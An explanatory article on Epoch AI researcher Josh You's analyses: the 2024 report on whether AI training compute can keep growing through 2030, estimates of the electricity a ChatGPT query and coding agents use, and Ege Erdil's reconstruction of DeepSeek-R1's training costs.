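# Josh You's analyses at Epoch AI: AI scaling to 2030, ChatGPT's energy use, DeepSeek and AI company computing

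## 2024: Josh You, Epoch AI and the report on AI scaling through 2030

Josh You is a researcher at Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that measures and forecasts the development of artificial intelligence. He studies how many chips AI companies buy, how much electricity the chips use, how much computing goes into a model and what it costs. According to his Epoch AI profile, he was a software engineer and a content writer before he joined, and he has a degree in computer science and mathematics from Carleton College. Epoch AI started in 2021 and keeps public databases of AI models, chips, data centers and companies.

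The institute publishes in several formats that differ in authority. Reports and papers are its formal research, and "data insights" are short analyses of a single trend. *Gradient Updates* is a weekly newsletter that Ege Erdil, then a senior researcher at Epoch, led from its start in December 2024. *Announcing Gradient Updates* (Erdil, 2024) describes it as less formal than a technical report and more substantial than a news brief. Its issues are signed opinion pieces. According to Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* page, they reflect their authors' views, which the institute does not necessarily endorse. Much of You's writing appears there, so You's claims are often not made on Epoch's behalf.

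A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train it, the developer feeds it text in small units called tokens (a token is about three quarters of an English word) and adjusts the parameters after each batch so that the model predicts the next token a little better. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference. Training and inference consist mostly of multiplications and additions, each of which counts as one FLOP. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6e25 FLOP, where "e25" means "times ten to the 25th power".

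Nvidia's H100 was the standard chip for this work in 2023 and 2024. It can perform about 2e15 FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, though developers typically achieve around 40% of that, a share known as utilization. Many other chips are now in use, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI does this by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

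### The question and the answer

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* came out on August 20, 2024. The byline in Longterm Wiki's copy of the report lists Jaime Sevilla, Tamay Besiroglu, Ben Cottier, Josh You, Edu Roldán, Pablo Villalobos and Ege Erdil. The report does not credit sections to individual authors, so all seven share credit for its estimates.

The training compute of the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year, the cautious end of the 4x to 5x range that Epoch AI had recommended earlier in 2024 as a baseline for forecasts. Sevilla and colleagues asked whether anything physical would stop this growth before 2030. The largest runs to date used about 5e25 FLOP, and six more years of fourfold growth would multiply that by 4^6, or 4,096, to about 2e29 FLOP. Such a model would use 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-4, which used 10,000 times as much as GPT-2.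 Sevilla and colleagues concluded that runs of this size will likely be feasible by the end of the decade.

In the report, a training run is "feasible" if enough electricity, chips and data could exist and one developer could assemble them. Josh You and his six coauthors mostly left aside whether any company would pay for such a run. They put the chips for a 2e29 FLOP training run at around $200 billion. They argue that someone might spend that much because workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, and an AI that could substitute for even part of that labor would justify very large investments. This argument about incentives has much less evidence behind it than the rest of the report.

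They then estimated four limits separately, each with an 80% confidence interval.

| Limit | Largest possible run in 2030 (FLOP) | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2e28 to 2e30 | Electricity available to US data centers |
| Chips | 1e29 to 5e30 | Packaging and memory production |
| Data | 6e28 to 2e32 | Stock of text, images and video |
| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 | Delays inside the computer cluster |

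The target of 2e29 lies within the first three ranges and well below the fourth. It is near the bottom of the chip range, so the authors expected power to be the first constraint and chips the second.

### Power

The power estimate starts from an actual run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling raise this to about 1,700 watts, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2e29 FLOP is about 5,000 times larger. It does not need 5,000 times the power, because Sevilla and colleagues expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030 (an improvement of 28% a year), a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double that, and runs to last three times as long, which spreads the same energy over more days. Together these make a factor of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24:

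5,000 ÷ 24 × 27 MW ≈ 5.6 GW

They rounded this to 6 GW. An aluminum smelter, among the most power-hungry of existing facilities, needs about one.

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* page now estimates that chip efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year. Over six years that compounds to about 7.5x, compared with 4x in the report. The same run would then need only about 3 GW, provided the newer figure does not already include some of the gain from lower precision.

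The report considers two ways to power a training run. A single campus could probably reach 1 to 5 GW by 2030, enough for 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP. Toward the top of that range, a 2e29 FLOP run would take more than 300 days. The alternative is to spread the run over many sites. Josh You and his six co-authors estimated total US data center capacity at 40 GW and assumed it would grow 15% a year to 90 GW. Ordinary uses such as websites and cloud storage would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI, ten times the 3 GW of late 2023.

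No single developer would get all 30 GW. The report assumes that one training run could use 26% of AI capacity, or about 8 GW. That share is the product of two assumptions. The first is that the best-equipped company in 2030 will own about 33% of the world's AI chips, as Google, which appeared to have the largest share, did at the start of 2024. The second is that this company will use 80% of its chips for training. The 80% comes from a rule of thumb that developers should use about as much computing to train a model as to run it. If training computing grows fourfold each year, running last year's model takes one unit while training the new one takes four, so training uses four fifths of the total.

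The central estimate is therefore 8 GW of supply against 6 GW of demand, a narrow margin, and most of the uncertainty comes from the 26% share assumed for a single run. The report's range for that share was 16% to 40%, and at 16% the supply falls to under 5 GW. Josh You later found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, which also makes 26% for a single run look high.

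Distance between sites is a fairly loose constraint on a distributed training run, because the sites need to exchange results only once per batch. Even on an 11,000-kilometer loop of fiber around the United States, each exchange would take about 110 milliseconds. That allows 240 million updates in 300 days, far more than a 2e29 FLOP run requires. The links would also need much more bandwidth than a single switch provides, but laying extra fiber would cost little compared with the chips.

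### Chips, data and latency

A training run of 2e29 FLOP needs about 16 million H100s running for six months at 40% utilization. Forecasts had Nvidia shipping 1.5 to 2 million in 2024. Production was limited by advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and by the supply of the high-bandwidth memory itself. Silicon wafers were not a constraint, since 2 million H100s would use only about 5% of the relevant capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them. Packaging capacity had recently been growing 30% to 100% a year, and memory production at a similar rate. Sevilla and colleagues projected that chip production would grow at the same pace. In their median case, one developer has 100 million H100-equivalents for training in 2030 (with a range of 20 million to 400 million), enough for 9e29 FLOP.

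The report's estimate of the data limit uses a finding from DeepMind's 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla, that a developer gets the most from a given amount of computing with about 20 training tokens per parameter. The indexed web holds around 500 trillion tokens after duplicates are removed. Dividing by 20 gives a model of 25 trillion parameters, and 6 × 25 trillion × 500 trillion comes to 7.5e28 FLOP, which the report rounds up to 8e28. Text alone falls short of 2e29 by a factor of about two and a half, but images and video make up the difference. The internet has roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, which add some 400 trillion tokens at 22 tokens per image or second. Because the best model size grows along with the data, compute rises with the square of the data, so doubling or tripling the data supports four or nine times as much compute.

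This is also the least certain of the four limits, and its range spans more than three orders of magnitude. Nobody knows how much a model learns about reasoning from video. The estimate leaves out synthetic data (text that AI models generate for training), which could raise the limit considerably. It also assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. Many models use only a fraction, and according to the report, these might run out of data at a scale ten times smaller.

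Latency is a different sort of limit because adding chips does not remove it. A model processes text one layer at a time, and the developer must finish each batch before starting the next because each batch changes the parameters. Larger batches reduce the number needed, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns. A larger model has more layers and needs more data, so training requires more sequential steps, while the time for each stays about the same. In one of the report's examples, each layer takes at least 120 microseconds per batch, and a batch holds 60 million tokens. A model of 700 trillion parameters would have about 900 layers and need a tenth of a second per batch. Training on some 230 million batches would take about nine months, the report's limit for a practical run, and use 6e31 FLOP. Slower communication between servers lowers this ceiling, but it remains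 more than ten times the 2030 target.

### The forecast against events

Chip production has followed the projection closely. If the number of chips grows 30% to 100% a year and new chips are 44% faster each year, total new computing power should grow between 1.9x (1.3 × 1.44) and 2.9x (2 × 1.44) a year. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported for Epoch AI that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth had been about 6x in 2023, when the H100 arrived. They also saw hints of a further slowdown, but these were not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

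At 2.5x a year, chip supply would grow about 240-fold over six years, while training compute would grow about 4,000-fold at 4x a year, leaving a gap of roughly 17x. Longer runs (3x) and 8-bit arithmetic (2x) cover a factor of six. Developers have to make up the remaining factor of nearly three by putting a larger share of the world's chips into one run. They have room to do this, since the 16,000 chips behind Llama 3.1 405B were about 1% or less of the world's stock at the start of 2024, well below 26%.

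Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025, as the largest known single training run, at about 5e26 FLOP. That was well above the 2e26 expected by then from 4x annual growth since mid-2024. By August 2026 the same trend reaches 8e26, and no confirmed run has matched that. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, since most leading developers no longer publish the figures outsiders would need to estimate their compute.

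The hardware for larger runs almost certainly exists. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, and expected SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July. It was still the world's largest in November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A site of that size could complete a run of about 1.4e28 FLOP under the 2024 report's assumptions of 40% utilization and six months of training. The 4x trend does not reach that level until 2028. However, SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, and Epoch AI cautions that a training run does not necessarily use a whole data center.

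The 1 to 5 GW campuses have also arrived early. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, held the record for power capacity at a single site in spring 2026, with about 1.1 GW. That record has been doubling every ten months, and at that pace a campus would pass 5 GW in early 2028.

The report's projections were furthest off on total power. In January 2026, Josh You and three colleagues estimated that the capacity of AI data centers worldwide had reached about 30 GW by the end of 2025, which Epoch AI compares with the peak demand of New York State. There is no equally direct figure for the United States, but Epoch AI's summary of the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the US about 75% of computing power, which would put American capacity somewhat above 20 GW. The 2024 projection of 3 GW growing 47% a year implies only 6.5 GW by that date. The two estimates use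 different methods and the 75% covers only the systems in the dataset, but neither could explain a threefold difference. The US has probably already reached the 30 GW projected for 2030, or will soon. Anthropic, which has an interest in more construction, projected in 2025 that the American AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028.

Sevilla and colleagues had called their power estimate conservative because it assumed that supply would not grow faster than utilities and analysts forecast. It turned out to be very conservative. The 26% assumption also matters less now, since 6 GW is a fifth of 30 GW but a much smaller share of the capacity now expected.

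In December 2025, Josh You wrote an issue of *Gradient Updates* with Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman and Jean-Stanislas Denain, "Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?", which argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The 2024 report had already given one reason to believe this. Even if AI developers had to pay for every new power plant themselves, the electricity for a training run in 2030 would cost only about 40% as much as the chips, so a company that can afford the chips can afford to pay well for power. The magazine Works in Progress argues that electricity is the main bottleneck because of delays in connecting to the grid, where the median wait for a new power plant has risen from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months. Spending more does not easily shorten this wait. But the wait was already long in 2024, and AI capacity grew several-fold anyway, which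 so far supports the view of You and his co-authors.

### Will construction times slow the growth?

Edelman and others at Epoch AI raised a different objection in a 2025 issue of *Gradient Updates*. They argued that scaling will slow because each step takes longer to build than the last. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data center takes one to two years, and building a chip factory takes four to five. They expected that investors would not commit a trillion dollars upfront, but would fund perhaps a tenfold increase and see what the resulting models earn before funding the next. Longer construction would therefore delay every later investment decision.

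Their best guess is that each tenfold increase in a company's computing adds about a year of lead time. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of computing, growing 2.2x a year. Simple extrapolation gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times push it back to about 2035. This argument concerns a company's total stock of computing, so training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of the chips.

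The evidence since then has mostly gone against the objection, at least on its timing. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centers in two years or less. The size of the largest site kept doubling every seven months until at least mid-2026, and by You's figures, OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3x a year, faster than the 2.2x in the argument. But chip factories have the longest delays on the list, and the industry has not yet needed new ones on the scale Edelman and colleagues had in mind. The possible deceleration in chip sales is what we would expect if they were right, but it is too slight to be strong evidence.

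The 2024 report put growth in the length of training runs at 20% a year, but Epoch AI later measured about 40%. At that rate, runs could reach a practical maximum of nine months sooner, around 2027. Beyond nine months, a developer gains more by starting later with better chips and methods, so any further growth in compute has to come from more or faster hardware.

Epoch's later forecasts nevertheless kept to the original conclusion. In August 2025, You and Owen (2025) returned to the power needs of the largest training runs, in work that also went into *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). A month later, David Owen wrote Epoch's broader forecast, *What will AI look like in 2030?* (Owen, 2025). He expects scaling to continue through 2030, with investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and judges that the obstacles of data,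 power and cost can be overcome. Google DeepMind, which is itself scaling up, commissioned the report, though Epoch's page for it attributes the conclusions to the authors alone. Owen is more reserved about the effects outside computing. Drugs that regulators approve by 2030 are already in development, so even very capable models are unlikely to have contributed to one on the market by then.

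## February 2025: how much electricity a ChatGPT query uses

The 2024 report was about the power needed to train models, but much of the public worry about AI and electricity concerned everyday use. That worry was often based on a claim, repeated by researchers and journalists, that a ChatGPT query uses about 3 watt-hours (Wh), ten times as much as a Google search. Three watt-hours would run a 10-watt LED bulb for 18 minutes. In February 2025, Josh You redid the calculation and estimated that a query uses about 0.3 Wh.

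### Where the 3 Wh came from

De Vries (2023), in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, a commentary in the journal Joule, reached the figure by two routes. One starts from a cost model by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*, had estimated that OpenAI needed 3,617 servers to run ChatGPT, each with eight A100s (the Nvidia chip before the H100). They assumed 13 million daily users who each received 15 responses, or 195 million responses a day. De Vries had every server draw its full 6.5 kilowatts around the clock:

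3,617 × 6.5 kW × 24 hours ≈ 564 MWh a day

564 MWh ÷ 195 million ≈ 2.9 Wh

The other calculation is much rougher. Alphabet's chairman had said that an exchange with a language model probably costs ten times as much as a keyword search, and Google had put a search at 0.3 Wh in 2009. Multiplying 0.3 Wh by ten gives 3 Wh. But the chairman was talking about cost, so this calculation assumes a tenfold difference in energy and can't be used as evidence of one.

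De Vries described 2.9 Wh as an upper limit, but others often repeated the figure without saying so. Patel and Ahmad had assumed that half the hardware sat idle, so counting every server at full power probably gave too high a figure. They had also assumed a model with 175 billion parameters and responses of 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words. Few chatbot answers are that long. SemiAnalysis counted the tokens in 84 real answers from Bing's chatbot and found an average of about 350. Josh You read Patel and Ahmad as also assuming 4,000 input tokens, though their phrase, "sequence length of 4k", could mean the prompt and the answer together.

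De Vries also cited a measurement of about 4 Wh per request for BLOOM, an open research model with 176 billion parameters. BLOOM's operators ran it without batching, answering one request at a time. A commercial service processes many requests together, so each time the chip reads the model's parameters from memory, it does work for many users.

### You's calculation

Josh You published the estimate in Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), an issue of *Gradient Updates*. Alex Erben and Ege Erdil helped with the research and calculations. The estimate uses GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model, as the typical case.

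GPT-4o is probably a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model has many groups of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any one token. The parameters it uses are its active parameters. Each takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so generating a token takes two FLOP per active parameter. The rest is a chain of short steps:

500 tokens × 2 FLOP × 100 billion active parameters = 1e14 FLOP

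1e14 FLOP ÷ 9.89e14 FLOP per second ≈ 0.1 second on an H100 at full speed

0.1 second ÷ 10% utilization = 1 second

1 second × 1,500 watts × 70% = 1,050 joules ≈ 0.3 Wh

A joule is one watt for one second, and 3,600 of them make a watt-hour.

None of these inputs came from OpenAI. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that GPT-4o has about 200 billion parameters in total, with a possible range of 100 to 400 billion. Josh You took the top of that range and assumed that a quarter are active, which is close to the ratio in the open Mixtral models. DeepSeek-V3 activates about one parameter in 18. If GPT-4o did the same, it would have 22 billion active parameters and a query would take less than 0.1 Wh. The 500-token guess is also high, since responses in a large dataset of chatbot conversations averaged fewer than 270 tokens.

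The power figures are better supported. A server with eight H100s can draw 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, and the data center adds another 10% to 20%, for a total of about 1,500 watts per chip. Microsoft researchers had found that chips typically draw 60% to 80% of their rated power during inference, so the estimate assumes 70%.

The shorter answer lowers the energy to a quarter of the SemiAnalysis model's figure, and the smaller number of active parameters lowers it by another factor of 1.75. Newer chips and the lower power draw explain most of the remaining difference.

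### The 10% utilization

Utilization is the hardest input to estimate, and the energy estimate is inversely proportional to it. Utilization is lower in inference than in training because the model generates one token at a time and the chip must reread the parameters from memory for each one, which leaves its arithmetic units waiting for data.

Josh You supported the 10% utilization estimate with market prices. Any company can offer Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, so those that do probably earn thin margins and charge close to what their chips cost. Generating a million tokens with this model takes about 8e17 FLOP. An H100 at full 8-bit speed performs 7.2e18 FLOP an hour and rented for about $2, so a fully used chip would generate a million tokens for $0.22. Providers charged $3.50 on average, about 16 times as much. Josh You called this "more than 10 times" and concluded that utilization is roughly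 10%.

The price comparison gives about 6% ($0.22 out of $3.50), measured against the H100's 8-bit speed. The energy calculation uses the chip's 16-bit speed, which is half as high, so the equivalent figure there is about 13%. Using 13% in place of 10% gives 0.23 Wh, so the price evidence supports an estimate slightly below You's. Using 6% would raise the estimate to nearly 0.5 Wh, but it would mix the two measures of speed. If providers make a profit, their chips are busier than the prices imply and the true figure is even lower.

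### Long inputs and the whole service

Josh You presented 0.3 Wh as an approximate figure. Other plausible assumptions about parameters, utilization and answer length could lower it to 0.1 Wh or raise it to between 1 and 4 Wh. The old figure is near the top of that range.

Long inputs change the result more than any of these. Josh You estimated that a query uses around 2.5 Wh with 10,000 tokens of input, about the length of a long magazine article, and about 40 Wh with 100,000 tokens, around 200 pages. The model has to process the whole input before it answers. Part of this work grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Another part, called attention, relates every token to the others, so it grows with the square of the length. At 10,000 tokens, the first part uses most of the energy. At 100,000, attention uses a comparable amount, which is why ten times the input takes 16 times the energy.

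The model stores the results of this work in a cache, so it processes a long document once rather than again with every message. Josh You also suspected that 40 Wh might be too high. Google's Gemini already accepted inputs of a million tokens or more, which would take an enormous amount of computation if the amount really grew with the square of the input's length, so Google had almost certainly found a more efficient method. It was not known whether OpenAI used one too.

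He then scaled the estimate up to the whole service. ChatGPT's users were sending a billion messages a day, which at 0.3 Wh each comes to 300 MWh a day, or 12.5 MW of continuous power. Training a model like GPT-4o took 20 to 25 MW for about three months. This comparison shows that the estimate is plausible, but it isn't independent evidence, because OpenAI has not published how much power ChatGPT uses.

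Josh You judged the training energy insignificant per user. But averaged over a billion messages a day for the nine months GPT-4o had been available, it comes to nearly 0.2 Wh per message, more than half the energy used to answer one.

### What OpenAI and Google disclosed

Four months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in his blog post "The Gentle Singularity" that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh (quoted in Willison, 2025). In December, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) described Altman's figure as corroborating You's estimate.

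Altman's figure is fairly weak corroboration of You's estimate because Altman did not explain what he had counted. In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Mytton asked whether a query means one exchange or a whole conversation, which models the average covers, and whether it includes cooling or training. An average over all of ChatGPT in June 2025 would also have included reasoning models and image generation, which You's figure leaves out.

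Google published far more detail in August. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured electricity use at the power supplies of the machines that run the Gemini app and found that the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, processors and memory 0.06, and idle spare machines and data center overhead 0.02 each. The total leaves out training, users' devices and the networks outside Google's data centers. Counting only the chips in Google's most efficient data centers would have given 0.10 Wh.

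To get its median, Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that handles the middle prompt. If a smaller model takes over the middle of the ranking, the median can fall sharply even though difficult prompts use as much energy as before. Elsworth and colleagues reported that the median had fallen 33-fold in a year, mostly through changes to the models. That implies about 8 Wh in May 2024, well above even de Vries's estimate. Google gave no token counts, so outsiders can't tell how long the median prompt or its answer was.

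### Independent estimates

Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, replaced You's assumed utilization with benchmark data on how many tokens a busy H100 server produces. They simulated three open models with more than 200 billion parameters and found a median of 0.31 Wh per query, with half of all queries between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. The researchers all work for Microsoft, which has an interest in low figures, but the models and the benchmark data are public.

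They also calculated that a billion such queries a day would use 0.73 GWh, or about 30 MW on average, compared with You's 12.5 MW. Part of the gap comes from an extra 31% for spare machines, networks and uneven demand. Most of it comes from long answers, which raise the average to nearly 0.56 Wh per query, far above the median. Multiplying a median by the number of queries therefore understates the total, including when the median is Google's 0.24 Wh.

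Their comparison of measurements also allows a direct test of You's method. ML.ENERGY, a benchmark that measures chips under realistic load, found that Llama 3.1 405B used 0.21 Wh for an average answer of 367 tokens. You's assumptions would give nearly 0.9 Wh for the same answer. The benchmark counts only the chips, but multiplying its result by 1.72, the ratio Google found between total energy and chip energy, still gives only 0.36 Wh. An earlier estimate for this model was higher than You's method would give. In May 2025, MIT Technology Review doubled ML.ENERGY's chip measurements to cover everything else and, according to figures that Willison quotes, got 6,706 joules, or 1.9 Wh. The newer measurement suggests that You's 10%, which he deliberately set low, was too low for a well-run service.

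*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates and recorded what each one counts. The 33 estimates for a short chat answer range from 0.03 to 3.3 Wh. Five of them describe the default model of a major chatbot or a typical large commercial service, and all five fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. These are You's estimate, Altman's, Google's, the Microsoft estimate and one that other researchers derived from GPT-4o's speed. Their agreement is good evidence that an ordinary text answer in 2025 took a few tenths of a watt-hour, but weaker evidence for any particular model, since OpenAI has never confirmed GPT-4o's size.

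Epoch AI's current figure is higher because it covers more, including a share of the energy spent developing the model. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message at around 0.6 Wh. Development includes experiments and abandoned models, which together take several times as much computing as the final training run.

| Estimate | Wh | What it counts |
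|---|---|---|
| de Vries | 2.9 | All of ChatGPT's estimated servers at full power, divided by requests |
| Josh You | 0.3 | A 500-token GPT-4o answer, with server and data center overhead |
| Sam Altman | 0.34 | An "average query", not defined |
| Elsworth and colleagues | 0.24 | Median Gemini text prompt, with idle machines and overhead |
| Oviedo and colleagues | 0.31 | Median query to large open models, with overhead |
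| Ostrovsky | 0.6 | A free chatbot's reply, with a share of development |

### Reasoning models and agents

Josh You had warned that reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, could use considerably more electricity. He put five questions from his own chat history to OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, and both produced about 2.5 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. Later estimates assume much longer answers. Oviedo and colleagues estimated 3.9 Wh per query for a median of 5,000 tokens. Bahi estimated 4.7 Wh for a reasoning answer, with a range of 1.1 to 34 Wh, though nine of the ten estimates behind that figure come from one study.

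Extended thinking uses more energy almost entirely because it produces more tokens. In measurements reported in *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), models produced 21% to 75% more tokens per problem with extended thinking switched on, but the energy per token changed by less than 1%.

Agents differ more from You's typical query. A coding agent reads files, runs commands and checks the results, and each step is a new request to the model that includes everything so far. According to production data in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026), the median request from GitHub's coding agent has 68,000 tokens of context, compared with about 1,000 or fewer in a chat. About 93% of the agent's context is already cached, so the model processes only about 5,000 new tokens.

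The first widely used estimate for agents built on You's. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026), a software developer, analysed his own logs. He took You's figure of 40 Wh for a 100,000-token input and split it between input and output in proportion to Anthropic's prices. This gave 390 Wh per million input tokens, 1,950 Wh per million output tokens and, also based on the prices, 39 Wh per million tokens read from the cache. His median session with Anthropic's Claude Code included 24 requests and used 41 Wh. His median working day used 1,300 Wh, more than 4,000 times You's figure for one chat query.

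Prices are a poor guide to energy, as Couch admits, and the 40 Wh was among Josh You's least certain numbers. Josh You suggested checking Couch's rates against Anthropic's total power. Couch's usage came to about 75 Wh per dollar at Anthropic's list prices, and scaling that to revenue of about $10 billion a year gives 85 MW. Josh You thought Anthropic used more than 80 MW for inference. Because 80 MW was a minimum, the check suggests that Couch's rates are not far too high, but they could be too low.

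The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimates a higher figure for heavier use, 150 Wh per Claude Code prompt, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh. His Climate Brink article *The real energy use of agentic AI* reports that 1,138 prompts over eight weeks in mid-2026 led to more than 14,000 requests and 3.2 billion processed tokens. About 96% of the tokens were cache reads. No AI company has disclosed how much energy a cache read takes, so Hausfather assumed 10% of the energy of fresh input and tried values from 1% to 25%.

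These two people use agents far more than most, so their figures do not describe a typical user. Laboratory measurements may not reflect commercial use either. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, an agent working alone used 63 times as much energy per output token as a fully loaded server, partly because the chips sat idle while its tools ran. A commercial service can use idle chips to serve other customers. The literature review *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026) calls the energy use of agents largely unexplored and suggests measuring energy per successful task.

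### Small queries and large totals

Josh You concluded from the 0.3 Wh figure only that using a typical chatbot adds little energy use compared with other everyday uses of electricity. An average American household uses over 28,000 Wh a day, so even at Epoch's later figure of 0.6 Wh per message, it would take over 400 messages a day to add 1%. In *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, the writer Andy Masley argues that chatbots are not a serious climate issue at present and that the climate movement should concentrate on larger sources, though he expects future AI to be a problem.

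Critics mostly accept the arithmetic but dispute its relevance. Mytton points out that energy per query doesn't measure total energy use, which also depends on how much people use AI. De Vries warned in 2023 that greater efficiency can increase total consumption by making AI cheaper to use. Hausfather considers the chat figures "basically right" but less and less representative of how people use AI.

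Josh You had acknowledged much of this from the start. He noted that AI could use around 10% of US electricity by 2030, up from about 0.3% in 2024, and said he did not dismiss concerns about its overall impact. Later forecasts are similar or higher. In their 2025 white paper, EPRI and Epoch AI projected that AI alone would use more than 5% of US generation by 2030, Latitude Media reported. EPRI now expects all US data centers to use 380 to 790 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030, or roughly 10% to 20% of what the country consumes today. Ostrovsky writes that US AI data centers could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade if current trends continue.

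The two claims don't conflict, because ordinary chat is a small part of the total. By July 2025 ChatGPT was receiving 2.5 billion queries a day. These would take about 31 MW at You's estimate per query, and about 76 MW at the Microsoft researchers' estimate. AI data centers worldwide had a capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, hundreds of times as much. Most of that power must go to other things, such as training, experiments, video and agents.

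Among individual uses of AI, agents are the most likely to add up to a large electricity demand. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each sent five short chat messages a day, the average demand would be 0.07 GW. If each sent twenty messages and delegated ten tasks to an agent, it would be 63 GW, about as much as all the world's data centers are expected to draw on average in 2026. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and it assumes that everyone's tasks would use as much electricity as Hausfather's.

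People also disagree about what energy to attribute to a query. Sending one more message doesn't cause any more training, so You's figure is better for someone deciding whether to send it. But companies train models because they expect people to use them, so someone dividing AI's total energy among its users should include development, as Epoch's 0.6 Wh figure does.

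## May 2025: DeepSeek-R1 and how far reasoning training can grow

Reasoning models go through an extra stage of training. In "How far can reasoning models scale?", a May 2025 issue of Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates*, Josh You concluded that developers could keep expanding this stage very fast for perhaps another year. By then it would use about as much computing as the largest training runs, and after that it could grow only as fast as those runs did.

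His argument relies on Ege Erdil's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on January 20, 2025. Josh You credits Erdil, who made the estimate in an earlier issue of the newsletter, and does not appear to have written his own analysis of DeepSeek. He shares credit for Epoch's November 2024 report on open models, which anyone can download. The report found that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones, and TIME names Ben Cottier as its lead researcher.

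### How reasoning training works

In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. In reasoning training, it attempts difficult problems and the developer rewards good answers, a method called reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's version, the model writes several answers to each problem. A program scores them, for instance by running the code or comparing the final number with the correct one. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers that scored above the group's average more likely, and repeats this thousands of times.

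A model can learn to reason without being shown how. While DeepSeek was training R1-Zero, the first version of R1, words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common in the model's answers. It is cheaper to train a model on worked solutions from an existing reasoning model. DeepSeek used both methods for the final R1.

### What DeepSeek-R1 cost

R1 is built on DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. Erdil, writing for Epoch AI, calculated that pre-training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3e24 FLOP. DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, and the speed it reported implies 2.66 million chip-hours, or $5.3 million at $2 an hour. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* gives DeepSeek's own total as $5.576 million, which includes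 some later stages of training.

Erdil found it implausible that DeepSeek had understated the cost, though many people suspected it. The figures imply that the chips ran at about 23% of their peak speed, which is unimpressive, so he thought the cost was if anything high for a model of this design. V3 outperformed Llama 3 70B with about half the compute, but it also used better methods.

DeepSeek had not published the cost of the reasoning training, so Erdil reconstructed it:

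8,000 steps × 1,024 problems × 64 answers × 4,000 tokens ≈ 2 trillion tokens

2 trillion tokens × 37 billion active parameters × 8 FLOP ≈ 6e23 FLOP

The last line uses 8 FLOP rather than the usual 6 because V3's attention method needs extra arithmetic. This comes to about 20% of the pre-training FLOP and costs about $1 million at the same utilization as pre-training. Erdil checked the result against DeepSeek's prices. Generating 2 trillion tokens would have cost $2.2 million at V3's original price and $600,000 at its discounted price.

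He was most uncertain about the number of problems and answers per step. He took both numbers from DeepSeek's earlier work, and half as many problems would halve the cost. The cost could also be higher, because R1 went through a second round of reasoning training that might have cost as much as the first. He kept $1 million as a central figure because he thought it equally likely to be too high or too low.

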